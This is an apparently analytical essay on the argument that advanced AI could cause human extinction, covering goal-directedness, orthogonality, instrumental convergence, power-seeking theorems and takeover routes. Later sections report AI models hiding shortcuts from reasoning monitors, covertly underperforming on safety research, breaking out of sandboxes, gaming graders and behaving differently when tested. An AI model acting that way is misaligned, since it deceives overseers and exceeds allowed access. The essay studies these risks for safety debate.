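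A disturbance can also be too large to correct, or hit a weak spot. Flint notes that a system with a separate "engine", such as the robot, may cope with almost anything that happens to the ball but still break down if someone tampers with the robot. A person who can't beat Stockfish on the board can close the laptop, and the program will do nothing to prevent it, because its calculations cover only the board. People could also change a system's target instead of shutting it down. These two options correspond roughly to oversight and alignment, two of the survival stories that Cappelen and colleagues describe.

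The standard argument is that a sufficiently capable AGI would have a model of the people around it and would treat the off switch as an obstacle. The argument therefore requires that the AGI have staying in operation as an instrumental goal, and that it steer a very wide range of things, including its own hardware and the people who maintain it. Stockfish plays chess far better than any human but lacks that range.

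Humans also steer. In another of Flint's examples, a team is building a house, and if someone removes a few walls overnight, the builders notice in the morning and put them back. Flint describes an existential catastrophe as life on Earth leaving its own basin, after which it no longer recovers. A conflict between people and an AGI would therefore involve two steering systems, each disturbing the other, and none of the definitions determines which would prevail.

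### Borderline cases

A thermostat meets Flint's definition, but Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent. If an electrician rewired the heater so that it cooled, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, and the room would get colder. They do count the thermostat together with its designers as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. They treat most AI systems trained by reward in the same way. Once training stops, the system's behaviour no longer adapts, so they consider the agent to be the training process, not the trained system.

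Natural selection has no designer, but it passes a similar test. If long necks had different effects on survival, giraffes would look different. Yudkowsky compares natural selection to Kasparov's play, since nobody can predict the exact form of the next organism. In the model of the laying birds, selection corrects a larger lag faster, much as a control system does. But selection has no foresight, so it can't preserve a harmful mutation for its usefulness in a thousand years.

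An evolving virus is the natural hazard that most resembles a steering system, because it responds to defences. When a vaccine stops most strains, any strain that evades it has an advantage and may spread. This correction happens in the population rather than in any single virus particle, and only through mutations that happen to arise. Smallpox never evolved a way around vaccination, and health workers eradicated it in the 1970s. Selection also favours strains that spread, and a strain that kills its hosts quickly may spread less. Disease is therefore a partial exception to the rule that natural hazards are undirected, but its steering is slow and does not aim at human deaths.

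An invasive species can steer towards one outcome and cause harm it isn't aiming at. Rats that reach an island will look for a way through a fence around a seabird colony, so each rat passes the causal test for steering towards eggs. But the rats would eat the eggs in the same way if the birds could replace them without limit. Whether the birds die out makes no difference to what the rats do, so the rats aren't aiming at the extinction they cause. An AGI might cause human extinction in this way. It would not aim to kill people, but it would correct for their attempts to interfere with whatever it was aiming at.

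A market also corrects for disturbances. After a bad harvest, the price of bread rises and merchants bring in grain from elsewhere. No single part of the market does this, and whether it counts as an agent depends on whether one looks at the whole market or at individual traders. A company is a clearer case, since it can plan years ahead, replace staff who leave and lobby to change laws that hinder it. Companies steer about as flexibly as anything that exists today, yet people live alongside them, perhaps partly because companies consist of people and sell to people. An AGI might not depend on humans in either way.

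An AI coding agent is harder to classify. When asked to fix a bug, it tries a change, runs a test, reads the error message and tries something else. If the user tells it that a command that used to list files now deletes them, it can stop using that command. It therefore passes the causal test during a task, at least for changes it can read about or notice, even though its underlying model stays fixed. It is also very retargetable, because one new sentence from the user can give it a different goal. Its range is much wider than Stockfish's, but still well short of what premise 4 requires.

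So whether something steers depends partly on where one draws its boundary and whether one includes the process that made it. In Yudkowsky's account, it also depends on the observer. He argues that talk of goals is useful when people can't predict a system's steps but can predict a narrow outcome despite disturbances. A mind able to calculate every event in Kasparov's brain would not need to mention his wish to win. This does little to weaken the extinction argument, which needs only a system that can correct for a very wide range of human responses, preferably before people make them. But showing that a system "has goals" in some sense therefore establishes very little about how dangerous it is.

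### Knowing the goal and the margin of skill

The passenger can predict that the car will reach the airport only because they know that the friend wants to go there, drives well enough and knows the city. Nobody has comparable knowledge about a future AGI. If the passenger knew only that the friend was a skilled driver, the most they could predict is that the car would end up wherever the friend wanted.

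Yudkowsky and Soares agree that skill at steering does not determine the goal. Their supplement on prediction and steering argues that as two forecasters improve, their forecasts become more alike, because there is only one reality to predict. Two generals on opposite sides of a war, however, can both be excellent and still pursue opposite ends. Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection by arguing that one can predict extinction without knowing an AGI's particular goal, provided that nearly all the goals it might have would not include people. The prediction is then only as secure as that claim. Quirk accepts that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but is less persuaded that it would certainly choose to.

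The forecast also depends on the size of the gap in skill. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 100 points above an opponent scores only 64% on average, so the winner of a single game is hard to predict. Stockfish's victory over a human is easy to foresee because the gap is about 700 points. No such rating exists for an AGI against humanity. Anyone who calls that result easy to foresee is assuming a very large gap, which is more plausible for a superintelligence than for the first AGI.

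### Chance and delay

In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* (2025), Lee argues that chess is a poor model of the world. Both players see the whole board, and the rules are simple enough for a program to look many moves ahead. By contrast, generals don't know where all the enemy's forces are, and even the best scientists are regularly surprised by their experiments. Lee also sees a tension in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, where they argue that AI systems are too complex for engineers to predict what training will produce, yet expect a superintelligence to master the complexity of living cells, perhaps within a week.

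Heninger draws a similar lesson from pinball. No intelligence can predict the ball's path between the discs for more than about 12 bounces, because nobody can measure or launch it more precisely than the width of an atom. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that in some domains there is a limit to what intelligence can achieve. The AI Impacts wiki summarises an argument by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman that great skill helps more with short-term goals than with long-term ones, because detailed prediction fails over long periods and even the best planners fall back on rules of thumb.

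Critics replied to Heninger that controlling something is different from predicting it. Expert pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and send it up ramps where its path is predictable, as Heninger acknowledges. A commenter on the essay on the forum LessWrong pointed out that a robot hand with a high-speed camera can win at rock-paper-scissors without predicting anything, because it detects the opponent's move as it forms and reacts in time. A player who didn't care about the rules could also open the pinball machine and change the score. Stockfish can't calculate a checkmate from the first move. It builds up small advantages and corrects as it goes, so Barak and Edelman's point applies more to long-range planning than to steering.

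*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* adds that any argument from chaos must be consistent with how much humans get done in the same chaotic world. To show that a superintelligence could do little better than humans, one would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth exploiting, which would be hard to reconcile with continued scientific progress.

These replies are convincing about chance, but less so about delay. A system can correct its course only as fast as it learns the results of its last action. A LessWrong commenter noted that people can design an mRNA vaccine in two days but may need a year or more to test, manufacture and approve it. The commenter meant this to show how far thought alone can go, but it also shows that much of the time goes on work that faster thinking would only partly shorten. An AGI might skip the safety trials, but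 if it needed to know how a new pathogen behaves in people, it would have to wait for the pathogen to act. Such delays would give people more time to respond, though they wouldn't by themselves stop the system from steering.

### Unequal resources

Chess players start with equal forces, so a small advantage in skill can decide the game. Lee argues that an AGI that turned against people would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. He notes that Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped to win the Second World War without gaining political power, while less brilliant leaders stayed in charge. That comparison is weak evidence, because neither man was trying to take power, and the difference in ability between Turing and Churchill was tiny compared with the difference the argument assumes between an AGI and people.

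Handicap chess offers a better test of whether skill can make up for missing resources. The developers of the chess program Leela have trained versions of it to play with pieces missing. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's strongest players:

| Leela's missing piece | Speed of games | Result for Leela |
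|---|---|---|
| Knight | Blitz | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | Blitz | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Queen | Bullet (even faster) | Drew the match |

According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), the program also beats grandmasters by wide margins in somewhat slower games when it starts without a rook. Without a queen, it is about even in blitz with a human just below the level of International Master, the title below grandmaster. A large material advantage therefore doesn't guarantee safety against a much better player. But a large enough one is sufficient, since stronger humans can expect to beat the program when it lacks a queen, even in blitz, where the speed favours a machine. A commenter on Heninger's essay similarly argued that even a perfect Go player would lose to an average one who started with enough extra stones. We can't infer from chess whether the disadvantage of an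 AGI confined to a few data centres would be like missing a rook or like missing nearly every piece.

Lee's last objection is that a person can avoid humiliation by Stockfish if they run another copy and play the moves it recommends, which gives them about an even chance. He expects people to have similar help against a rogue AGI, because rival companies will soon have systems nearly as capable. If this worked, the relevant gap would be between the best AI and humans advised by the second-best, which is considerably narrower. But a copy of Stockfish recommends the moves it rates best to whoever runs it, whereas people could rely on a second AGI only if its developers had succeeded in giving it the goals they intended. If similar training methods had made the first system misaligned, the second might be misaligned too.

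## Why a highly capable system might have goals that leave humans out

An AGI can have the wrong goals only if it has goals, and much useful software, such as a translation program, has none. MIRI gives two reasons to expect AGI to be different. First, customers will pay for systems that pursue goals, so the leading companies are trying to build them. Second, MIRI thinks that completing a long project despite many surprises is essentially the same thing as pursuing a goal.

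### Why long tasks reward persistence

Suppose a project has 100 steps, and each step has a 5% chance of going wrong. A system that gives up at the first problem will finish the project 0.6% of the time, while one that finds a way round nine problems in ten will finish it 61% of the time. Training that rewards finished projects will therefore strongly favour systems that keep going. MIRI cites OpenAI's 2024 model o1, which planned further ahead and acted more tenaciously than earlier models.

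MIRI argues that the same persistence makes a system dangerous. If its goal is to get a ball up a hill, a person in the way is an obstacle, just as a wall is. An engineer who wants to switch the system off or change its goal is also an obstacle, because either action would make the ball less likely to reach the top.

The arithmetic gives a reason to expect systems that get round broken tools and missing files, but not necessarily systems that get round the person who set the task. A builder can be willing to find another supplier when the timber fails to arrive without being willing to lock the client out of the house. Developers can reward the first kind of persistence and penalise the second, though they may not succeed in separating them.

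In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts points out that "goal-directed" covers a wide range of systems, from a thermostat to a system that keeps a room at 68°F by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire. The second system is close to a utility maximiser, which always takes the action that scores best on a fixed measure of how good each outcome is. A maximiser has a reason to control anything that could affect its score, so a great many goals become dangerous when a maximiser pursues them.

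Grace calls systems at the mild end "weak pseudo-agents", which make some result more likely without searching for new ways to bring it about. For example, a cleaning robot might run on a huge number of fixed rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It could tidy a house reliably without ever looking for strange new ways to do so or trying to improve itself.

If a maximiser does damage whenever its goal is slightly off, customers may prefer less goal-directed systems, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. But this preference protects people only from harm that the buyer notices and has to bear. Grace accepts that some of the harm would fall on others, and that the market would therefore produce more goal-directed systems than is good for society.

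Another argument that a capable system might become a maximiser comes from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, a system that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes resources or behaves as if it had a consistent set of probabilities and a utility function. For example, someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples will pay a little for each swap and end up with the fruit they started with and less money. A capable system might notice this waste and correct its preferences until it resembled a maximiser.

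Grace doubts that the corrections would always work. A system might prefer apples to bananas, rank bananas equal to oranges, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. If it tries to fix this by ranking oranges equal to pears, it is just as inconsistent as before, because bananas, oranges and pears now rank equally, yet it still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples. Grace suspects that such failures are rarer than successful repairs. More broadly, she argues that the pressure towards consistency has finite strength, and that nobody has measured whether it is enough to produce a dangerous system in the time available.

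Part of this criticism is out of date. Grace imagined an economy where most demand was for systems like image generators, which transform an input and stop, but companies now sell agents that work through long coding tasks. Even so, an agent can work through a long task without having any goals for what happens afterward. Grace argues that only long-term goals give a system a reason to take over the world. Someone who cares most about winning a timed chess game shouldn't spend the game raising money for better chess training. People plan years ahead but rarely a century ahead, so companies may have little reason to train systems with very distant goals.

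In *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith makes the case without assuming that AI systems maximise utility. Carlsmith requires only that systems make and carry out plans using a model of the world that accurately represents what they could gain from power over people. Some coding agents already plan in this sense. In April 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 through this route at about 5%, and by May 2022 at more than 10%. In these scenarios humanity permanently loses power, but not everyone necessarily dies.

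### Why intelligence does not settle the goal

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, and he uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. The thesis is his answer to an objection many people raise when they first hear the argument for extinction risk, that a truly intelligent machine would understand that killing everyone is wrong.

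Bostrom allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Otherwise, intelligence and goals can vary independently. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. On a Monday, the man would choose agony the next day over a mild ache on Wednesday. His preference may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning.

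The thesis can be true even if there are moral truths, and even if anyone who fully grasped them would feel moved to act on them. A system could be brilliant at planning and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them fully.

Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis is about which combinations are logically possible, and that it doesn't imply that any particular goal is easy to build into a machine. It therefore can't establish premise 3 by itself, because a combination can be possible without being likely. The thesis refutes the reply that intelligence guarantees good goals, but leaves open how often good goals will occur.

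Bostrom also claimed that a superintelligence that cares only about calculating the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare. This was plausible when people expected programmers to write the goal into the machine. It is less clearly true of a language model, which learns from an enormous amount of human discussion of morality before its developers begin to shape its behaviour. MIRI thinks current methods are poor at giving a system any particular goal, simple or complicated.

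Yudkowsky and Soares's contrast between forecasts, which become more alike as forecasters improve, and goals, which need not, rests on the fact that developers can score forecasts against reality. An online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains how to do this so that a system learns to make honest predictions. Suppose a model thinks there is an 80% chance that the sky will be blue, and it earns points equal to the probability it gave to whatever happened. If it reports 80% for blue and 20% for anything else, it earns an average of

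0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

If it claims to be certain of blue, it scores 0.8. Training with this score would teach it to exaggerate its confidence. If the score is instead the logarithm of the probability, a wrong claim of certainty scores negative infinity, and the honest report scores best on average.

More data and computing power tend to correct a model's mistakes about facts, because those mistakes can be tested. Developers have no comparable test for a system's goals, because they have no fact about what it should pursue to check those goals against. An error in the goals may therefore persist as the system becomes more capable.

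This contrast holds for capability alone, but developers also have people and other models judge how a system behaves, and they adjust the system accordingly. Whether it ends up with a bad goal depends largely on how well that process works.

### How training can produce an unintended goal

A modern AI model is a network with a huge set of adjustable numbers. It first learns to predict text. Developers then give it tasks, score what it does, and adjust the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. No one writes a goal into the network. Two models with different goals will get the same score if they behave the same way during training, and the difference may appear only later.

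Sometimes a model with the unintended goal will even score better in training. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* gives the example of a company whose written rules require the model to be honest, but whose training rewards it for appearing honest. Suppose raters can check nine in every ten answers. On those nine, an honest model and a model that is honest only when raters can check will do equally well. On the tenth, a pleasing falsehood may score higher than a disappointing truth. Training would then favour the model that is honest only when raters can check, although everyone involved wanted an honest one.

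MIRI distinguishes outer alignment, which means choosing a goal that would be safe for a very capable system to pursue, from inner alignment, which means getting that goal, or any chosen goal, into the system. It considers inner alignment the more basic problem and illustrates it with evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, but it produced humans who like sweet and fatty food. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. MIRI expects training to produce similar stand-ins for the intended goal. They would match it well enough in training, but would stop matching it once a system was intelligent enough to create new situations.

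An obvious weakness of the comparison is that evolution had no engineers, whereas developers can test a model on the equivalent of junk food, see what goes wrong and train it again. MIRI concedes that deep learning is much less random than natural selection, but thinks both tend to find simple solutions first and build on them. It also warns that retraining may change only a model's surface behavior.

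*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which Google penalized the model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty was meant to discourage shortcuts and instead taught the model to stop writing about them. Google found the mistake because it could compare what the model wrote with what the model did, which may be harder with a more capable system.

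### The case that trained systems will have human values

Grace thinks the goals of trained systems may turn out to be close enough to human ones. Most people would accept a future shaped by someone whose values differed somewhat from their own. Human values therefore form a region rather than a point, and an AI system's values need only fall inside or near it. Grace argues that for safety, the gap between what developers aim for and what training produces must be small enough, not zero, and that more training data should narrow it.

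She compares this with image generators. Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile, because leaving out a single component, such as the dislike of boredom, could make the future worthless. Grace replies that human faces are fragile by the same standard, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet programs that learn from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might forget it, just as a person writing down human values from memory might forget the dislike of boredom.

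This is a good reply to the idea that developers would have to list everything people care about. It is a weaker reply to the worry that training will produce the wrong goals, because a missing nose is visible, whereas a model that gives the right answers for the wrong reasons looks the same as one that gives them for the right reasons. Grace acknowledges that if training accidentally produced a system that understood its situation and only pretended to share its developers' goals, its real goals "could be just about anything". MIRI similarly points out that a system can give the answers its developers want on an ethics test without having human values. A system can know what people value, as a con artist does, and use that knowledge for something else.

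Even so, extinction requires a larger error in a system's values than most discussions of alignment consider. A system with a slightly wrong idea of justice might govern badly, but nearly all recognisably human values count everyone's death as terrible. Premise 3 therefore requires training to produce values that are very different from human ones, or that differ specifically in how much they value human survival.

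### Why different goals might lead to the same means

Developers who can't tell which goal a system has may still be able to predict some of what it will do. Omohundro used "drives" to mean intermediate goals that are useful for almost any final goal, such as self-improvement. A drive is a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so designers may be able to prevent it.

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some instrumental goals would make a wide range of final goals more likely to be achieved in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent systems are likely to pursue them. A machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi will calculate more of them if it stays switched on, keeps that goal and gets more computers. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because nobody would say that people have a drive to file their tax returns, even though filing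 them helps most people pursue their other goals.

A system with a modest goal won't necessarily behave modestly. Bostrom describes a system whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32, then check the checks, and so on without end. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the system will continue as long as checking has no downside under its goals. If there were any such downside, it would eventually stop.

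Bostrom also lists exceptions. A system with reliable advisers may not need to be more intelligent itself, and a sea squirt larva digests part of its own brain once it has attached itself to a rock for life. A system that faces equally strong competitors may lose more than it gains by grabbing resources. The clearest cases of convergence involve a superintelligence with no serious rivals. Carlsmith contrasts such systems with a nuclear meltdown, which may do terrible damage but remains passive. A system seeking power would actively resist the people trying to clean up.

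### What the power-seeking theorem proves

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave the first formal theory of this idea. It models the world as a finite set of states. Each action moves the agent from one state to another, and a reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

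A small example shows how the result works. A robot stands at a fork. If it goes left, it switches off for good. If it goes right, it enters a corridor with three rooms, chooses one and stays there forever. Suppose the four possible endings (off, room A, room B and room C) have rewards of 10, 5, 3 and 1 in some order, and only the long-run average reward counts.

There are 24 ways to assign the four rewards. In six of them, switching off gets the 10, and the robot should go left. In the other 18, one of the rooms gets it, and the robot should go right. The same count holds for any four different numbers. If there were 99 rooms, going right would be best under 99% of the assignments. This is true even if the robot has no fear of death, because more endings lie to the right and the best one is more likely to be there.

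Turner and colleagues proved a general version. It applies when the options that follow one action include a copy of those that follow another. For any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements then favour the action with more options as favour the other. They define the power of a state as the best result an agent could achieve from there, averaged over many reward functions. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 0.5. The corridor has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three random numbers.

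The theorem also applies to the video game Pac-Man. When going left means a ghost kills the player at once, and going elsewhere keeps thousands of final situations within reach, most reward functions make it best not to go left. These include functions that look nothing like the game's normal score.

In the mathematics, being off is a state like any other. By the same count, most reward functions would have the robot avoid ending up in room A. But in a larger building the robot can visit room A and leave again, whereas it can't come back from being switched off permanently.

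Turner and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their result. It covers optimal policies in finite, fully observable worlds, and even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal. It weights every rearrangement of the rewards equally, although developers try to choose good reward functions. In some environments, seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. The researchers also didn't establish when a power-seeking agent would take power away from others. They expect their main conclusions to extend to more realistic systems, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

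### How far the theorem supports a prediction

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examines what follows if a superintelligence has random goals. Gallow first distinguishes whether something would be useful from whether it is worth pursuing, which people often confuse. A billion dollars would help most people get what they want, but it doesn't follow that most people will try to become billionaires, since trying takes time and will probably fail. Similarly, power could be useful to nearly every AI system without being worth pursuing. A system whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop and gather resources on the way.

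Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's thesis also needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, or help achieve it. If a tenth backup copy raises a system's chance of success from 99.99% to 99.991%, the system has some reason to make the copy, but that reason might not outweigh even a small drawback.

Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all the desires she could have. For any two actions, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second. When she has three or more options, however, she tends to keep her present desires and to choose actions that have more predictable results or lead to further choices.

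The last of these resembles the result about the robot. Suppose Sia can take prize A today or wait, take prize B tomorrow or wait, and so on through ten prizes. Only one of her ten possible plans takes prize A, so if she is equally likely to choose any of them, there is a 90% chance that she will wait. But a bias towards further choices can also lead her to risk her survival. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and gets the same choice again each time she survives. More of her plans begin with roulette than with safety, so she will probably play.

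Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked to pick a number up to a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either. Similarly, Sia might be very unlikely to exterminate humanity, even if that is more likely than Sia taking up gardening. This is only partly reassuring, because many different plans could lead to human extinction, and the overall risk depends on their combined probability.

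Gallow disagrees with Turner and colleagues largely because they allow for different kinds of goals. In the corridor example, the robot's rewards depend only on where it ends up, while Sia can also care about what she does on the way. Gallow thinks goals like Sia's are more realistic, since a machine that values calculating pi might dislike interrupting its calculations to destroy humanity.

### Goals about how things are done

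Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Owen Cotton-Barratt's Quick takes*, makes the same point about AI goals in general, rejecting the assumption that most possible goals concern only outcomes. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and ten ways of reaching each. A goal that ignores the route must value all ten ways of reaching an outcome equally, while a goal that can take the route into account may value each of the 100 combinations differently. A goal chosen at random from this second group would almost never ignore the route.

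Counting possible goals is weak evidence about which ones training will produce, and this applies as much to Cotton-Barratt's count as to the others. His better argument is that developers will try to teach systems to care about how they act. They want assistants that tell the truth and ask before deleting files. If the training goes wrong, he expects it to produce mistaken preferences about how to act more often than no such preferences.

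Some of these preferences would stop a system from pursuing the instrumental goals that Bostrom describes. A system that objected to acting without permission wouldn't seize a data centre, however useful it might be. Many other preferences, such as one for tidy code, would make no difference. Cotton-Barratt also considers the evolutionary argument that the systems that end up with the most power will tend to be those that sought it. He replies that other people and systems can punish power-seeking, so it may not be the best way to gain power. He still takes purely outcome-focused goals seriously, because someone might deliberately build a system that has them, or a system might adopt them by modifying itself.

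*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* applies a similar idea to safety. It argues that developers mostly need systems that follow instructions and refuse to go rogue, and that the refusal should apply directly to actions. Such a system might have odd long-term preferences and still be safe if it reliably rejected certain options regardless of what they would achieve. The standard case for extinction risk requires these refusals to fail, either because training never instilled them or because the system abandons them when it has enough to gain.

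### Stronger and weaker versions of the thesis

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the existing arguments fall short of what the standard case needs. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he examines the leading defences of instrumental convergence and concludes that none establishes a version strong enough to show that AI systems would disempower humanity. Showing that a system would seek enough power to overrule everyone is much harder than showing that money helps with most goals.

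Even goal preservation, the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow finds most plausible, has critics. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require a system to keep its goals. Someone who has given up the ambition of becoming a pianist is not irrational to stop practising. But a system working towards a goal might still resist a change that would stop the work, even if rationality doesn't require it to.

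*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes a position between Bostrom and his critics. It argues that there is some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but that the claim may predict little, because we often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power until we know what the agent wants. An army is more useful than a patent for some purposes and less useful for others. The claim predicts more about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, since control over almost everything includes both the army and the patent. The extinction argument is about agents of this kind, so instrumental convergence may be a better guide to the most dangerous AI systems than to ordinary ones.

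These criticisms show that certain arguments for danger are incomplete, but they don't show that AGI would be safe. Gallow concludes that researchers need to find out what desires AI systems are likely to have.

### How models behaved in 2026

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

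The incidents support MIRI's concern about persistence, since the models kept going when they had reason to stop. They are weaker evidence for premise 3, because the models were pursuing the task they were given, and Anthropic's findings don't point to a further goal that left humans out.

Later tests were more encouraging. They took place in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1% (Help Net Security, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Developers can evidently greatly reduce a specific kind of bad behaviour from one version to the next.

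Mythos 5.2 also more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that a pre-release version considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, 3.1% is too low an estimate for ordinary use. Suspicion probably doesn't fully explain the low score, because Claude Opus 5.5 scored 3.3% on the same tests and presumably voiced less suspicion.

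OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), which is harder to classify, reports that the company's GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks presented as safety research, and about 16% on matching tasks presented as research into making AI more capable. The model didn't disclose that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, and OpenAI didn't find the exact cause.

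Training clearly produced a tendency here that the developers didn't intend and had trouble detecting. But the drop in performance went along with ethical doubts about the work, which included teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks. A system can therefore have recognisable scruples and still deceive the people trying to oversee it, which gives some support both to MIRI, who expect unintended goals, and to Grace, who expects roughly human ones.

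Google tested Gemini 4 Argon in situations designed to tempt it to sabotage safety monitoring and found no sabotage. But in rare cases during training, the model tried to game its grading. The strength of a result like this depends partly on the number of trials. If a model commits no sabotage in 1,000 independent trials, its true rate in those conditions could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. That rate might be tolerable in a coding assistant but disastrous in a system with many chances to seize control.

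More trials wouldn't remove the main difficulty, which is that no test can offer a model a real chance to take over the world. MIRI compares this to giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to judge whether they would abuse real power. Current models are also far from the near-absolute power at which instrumental convergence becomes most predictive, so their good behaviour is weak evidence that a superintelligence would be safe, and their recklessness is weak evidence that it would want people out of the way. Tendencies can also change between generations. OpenAI found essentially no gap between safety and capabilities work in the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so tests of that model would have given no warning of what GPT-6 Astra did.

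## Human extinction as a side effect, and whether an AI would prevent it

A superintelligence could kill people without aiming to. MIRI compares humans to the crabgrass on a construction site, which builders destroy without thinking about it. If a system's goals gave no weight to people, pursuing those goals could make the Earth unlivable for them. They would die because their environment had changed, as many extinct species did, but the change would be a side effect of the system's work towards something else.

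### Three routes to extinction

MIRI expects a misaligned superintelligence to endanger people in three ways. It could use up what they live on, remove them as potential rivals, or build so much that the Earth becomes too hot and polluted for them.

The first route exists because resources help with almost any goal. Air, water, sunlight and human bodies are all matter or energy that an AI could use for something else. Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI could mine asteroids and use the Earth's resources too. He is answering the common objection that the Earth holds so little compared with the rest of the solar system that the AI might as well leave it alone. An indifferent system would harvest the forests whenever they held more energy than harvesting them took. It could also kill everyone without touching the Earth, by enclosing the Sun in a shell of solar collectors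 (a Dyson sphere) and leaving the planet to freeze.

On the second route, deaths would be a means to the system's goal rather than a side effect. People who have built one superintelligence could build another with different goals that might be a serious competitor, and the first could kill them to prevent this. Soares thinks killing people would be easier than monitoring them closely enough to stop them. A commenter on his essay argues that monitoring would take few resources, since several AI guards for every human would need little energy compared with the human's own metabolism. If so, a system firmly in control would have little reason to kill people for its own safety, though one with less secure control might have more.

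The third route is the spread of infrastructure. Factories that build more factories multiply exponentially, giving off heat and waste. MIRI thinks this could make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who disagrees with Soares about much else, says in a reply to the same essay that a climate wrecked by rapid industrialisation is a more plausible danger than a Dyson sphere.

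### Why nature would not recover

A superintelligence that had wiped out humanity would still be there, using the sunlight and matter that plants need. Wildlife could recover only if the system stopped expanding, or if its goals gave some weight to living things. People who imagine humanity dying out in a nuclear war instead sometimes take comfort in the thought that wildlife would return. In that case, the soot would eventually fall out of the sky, and forests could spread over the ruined cities because nothing else would be using the sunlight.

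The change would also keep speeding up. The laying birds could survive a steady change if they evolved quickly enough, but if industry doubled every year, conditions would worsen faster each year, and a population that kept pace at first would soon fall behind.

If people tried to halt the expansion by destroying factories, the system would work around them. It might ignore people who only tried to keep cool. Adaptations such as air-conditioned shelters would protect them from the heat for a while, as they usually do, but people would have to keep adapting to worse conditions with no way to remove the cause.

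### How much heat it would take

Almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Humanity uses about 620 exajoules a year, and dividing by the number of seconds in a year gives 2 × 10¹³ watts. For comparison, each square metre facing the Sun at the Earth's distance receives about 1,361 watts. The Earth's disc covers 1.27 × 10¹⁴ square metres, and the planet reflects about 30% of the light, so it absorbs

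1,361 × 1.27 × 10¹⁴ × 0.7 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts.

Human energy use is therefore about 1/6,000 of absorbed sunlight. Reaching a tenth would take 600-fold growth, or a little over nine doublings, since 2⁹ is 512.

A planet radiates energy in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. The Earth radiates to space roughly as an object at 255 kelvin would. If it had to get rid of a tenth more energy, that temperature would rise to

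255 × 1.1^(1/4) ≈ 261 kelvin,

a warming of about 6°C. Feedbacks such as melting ice would probably add to this. Three more doublings would bring the extra heat to 80% of absorbed sunlight and the warming to about 40°C, again before feedbacks.

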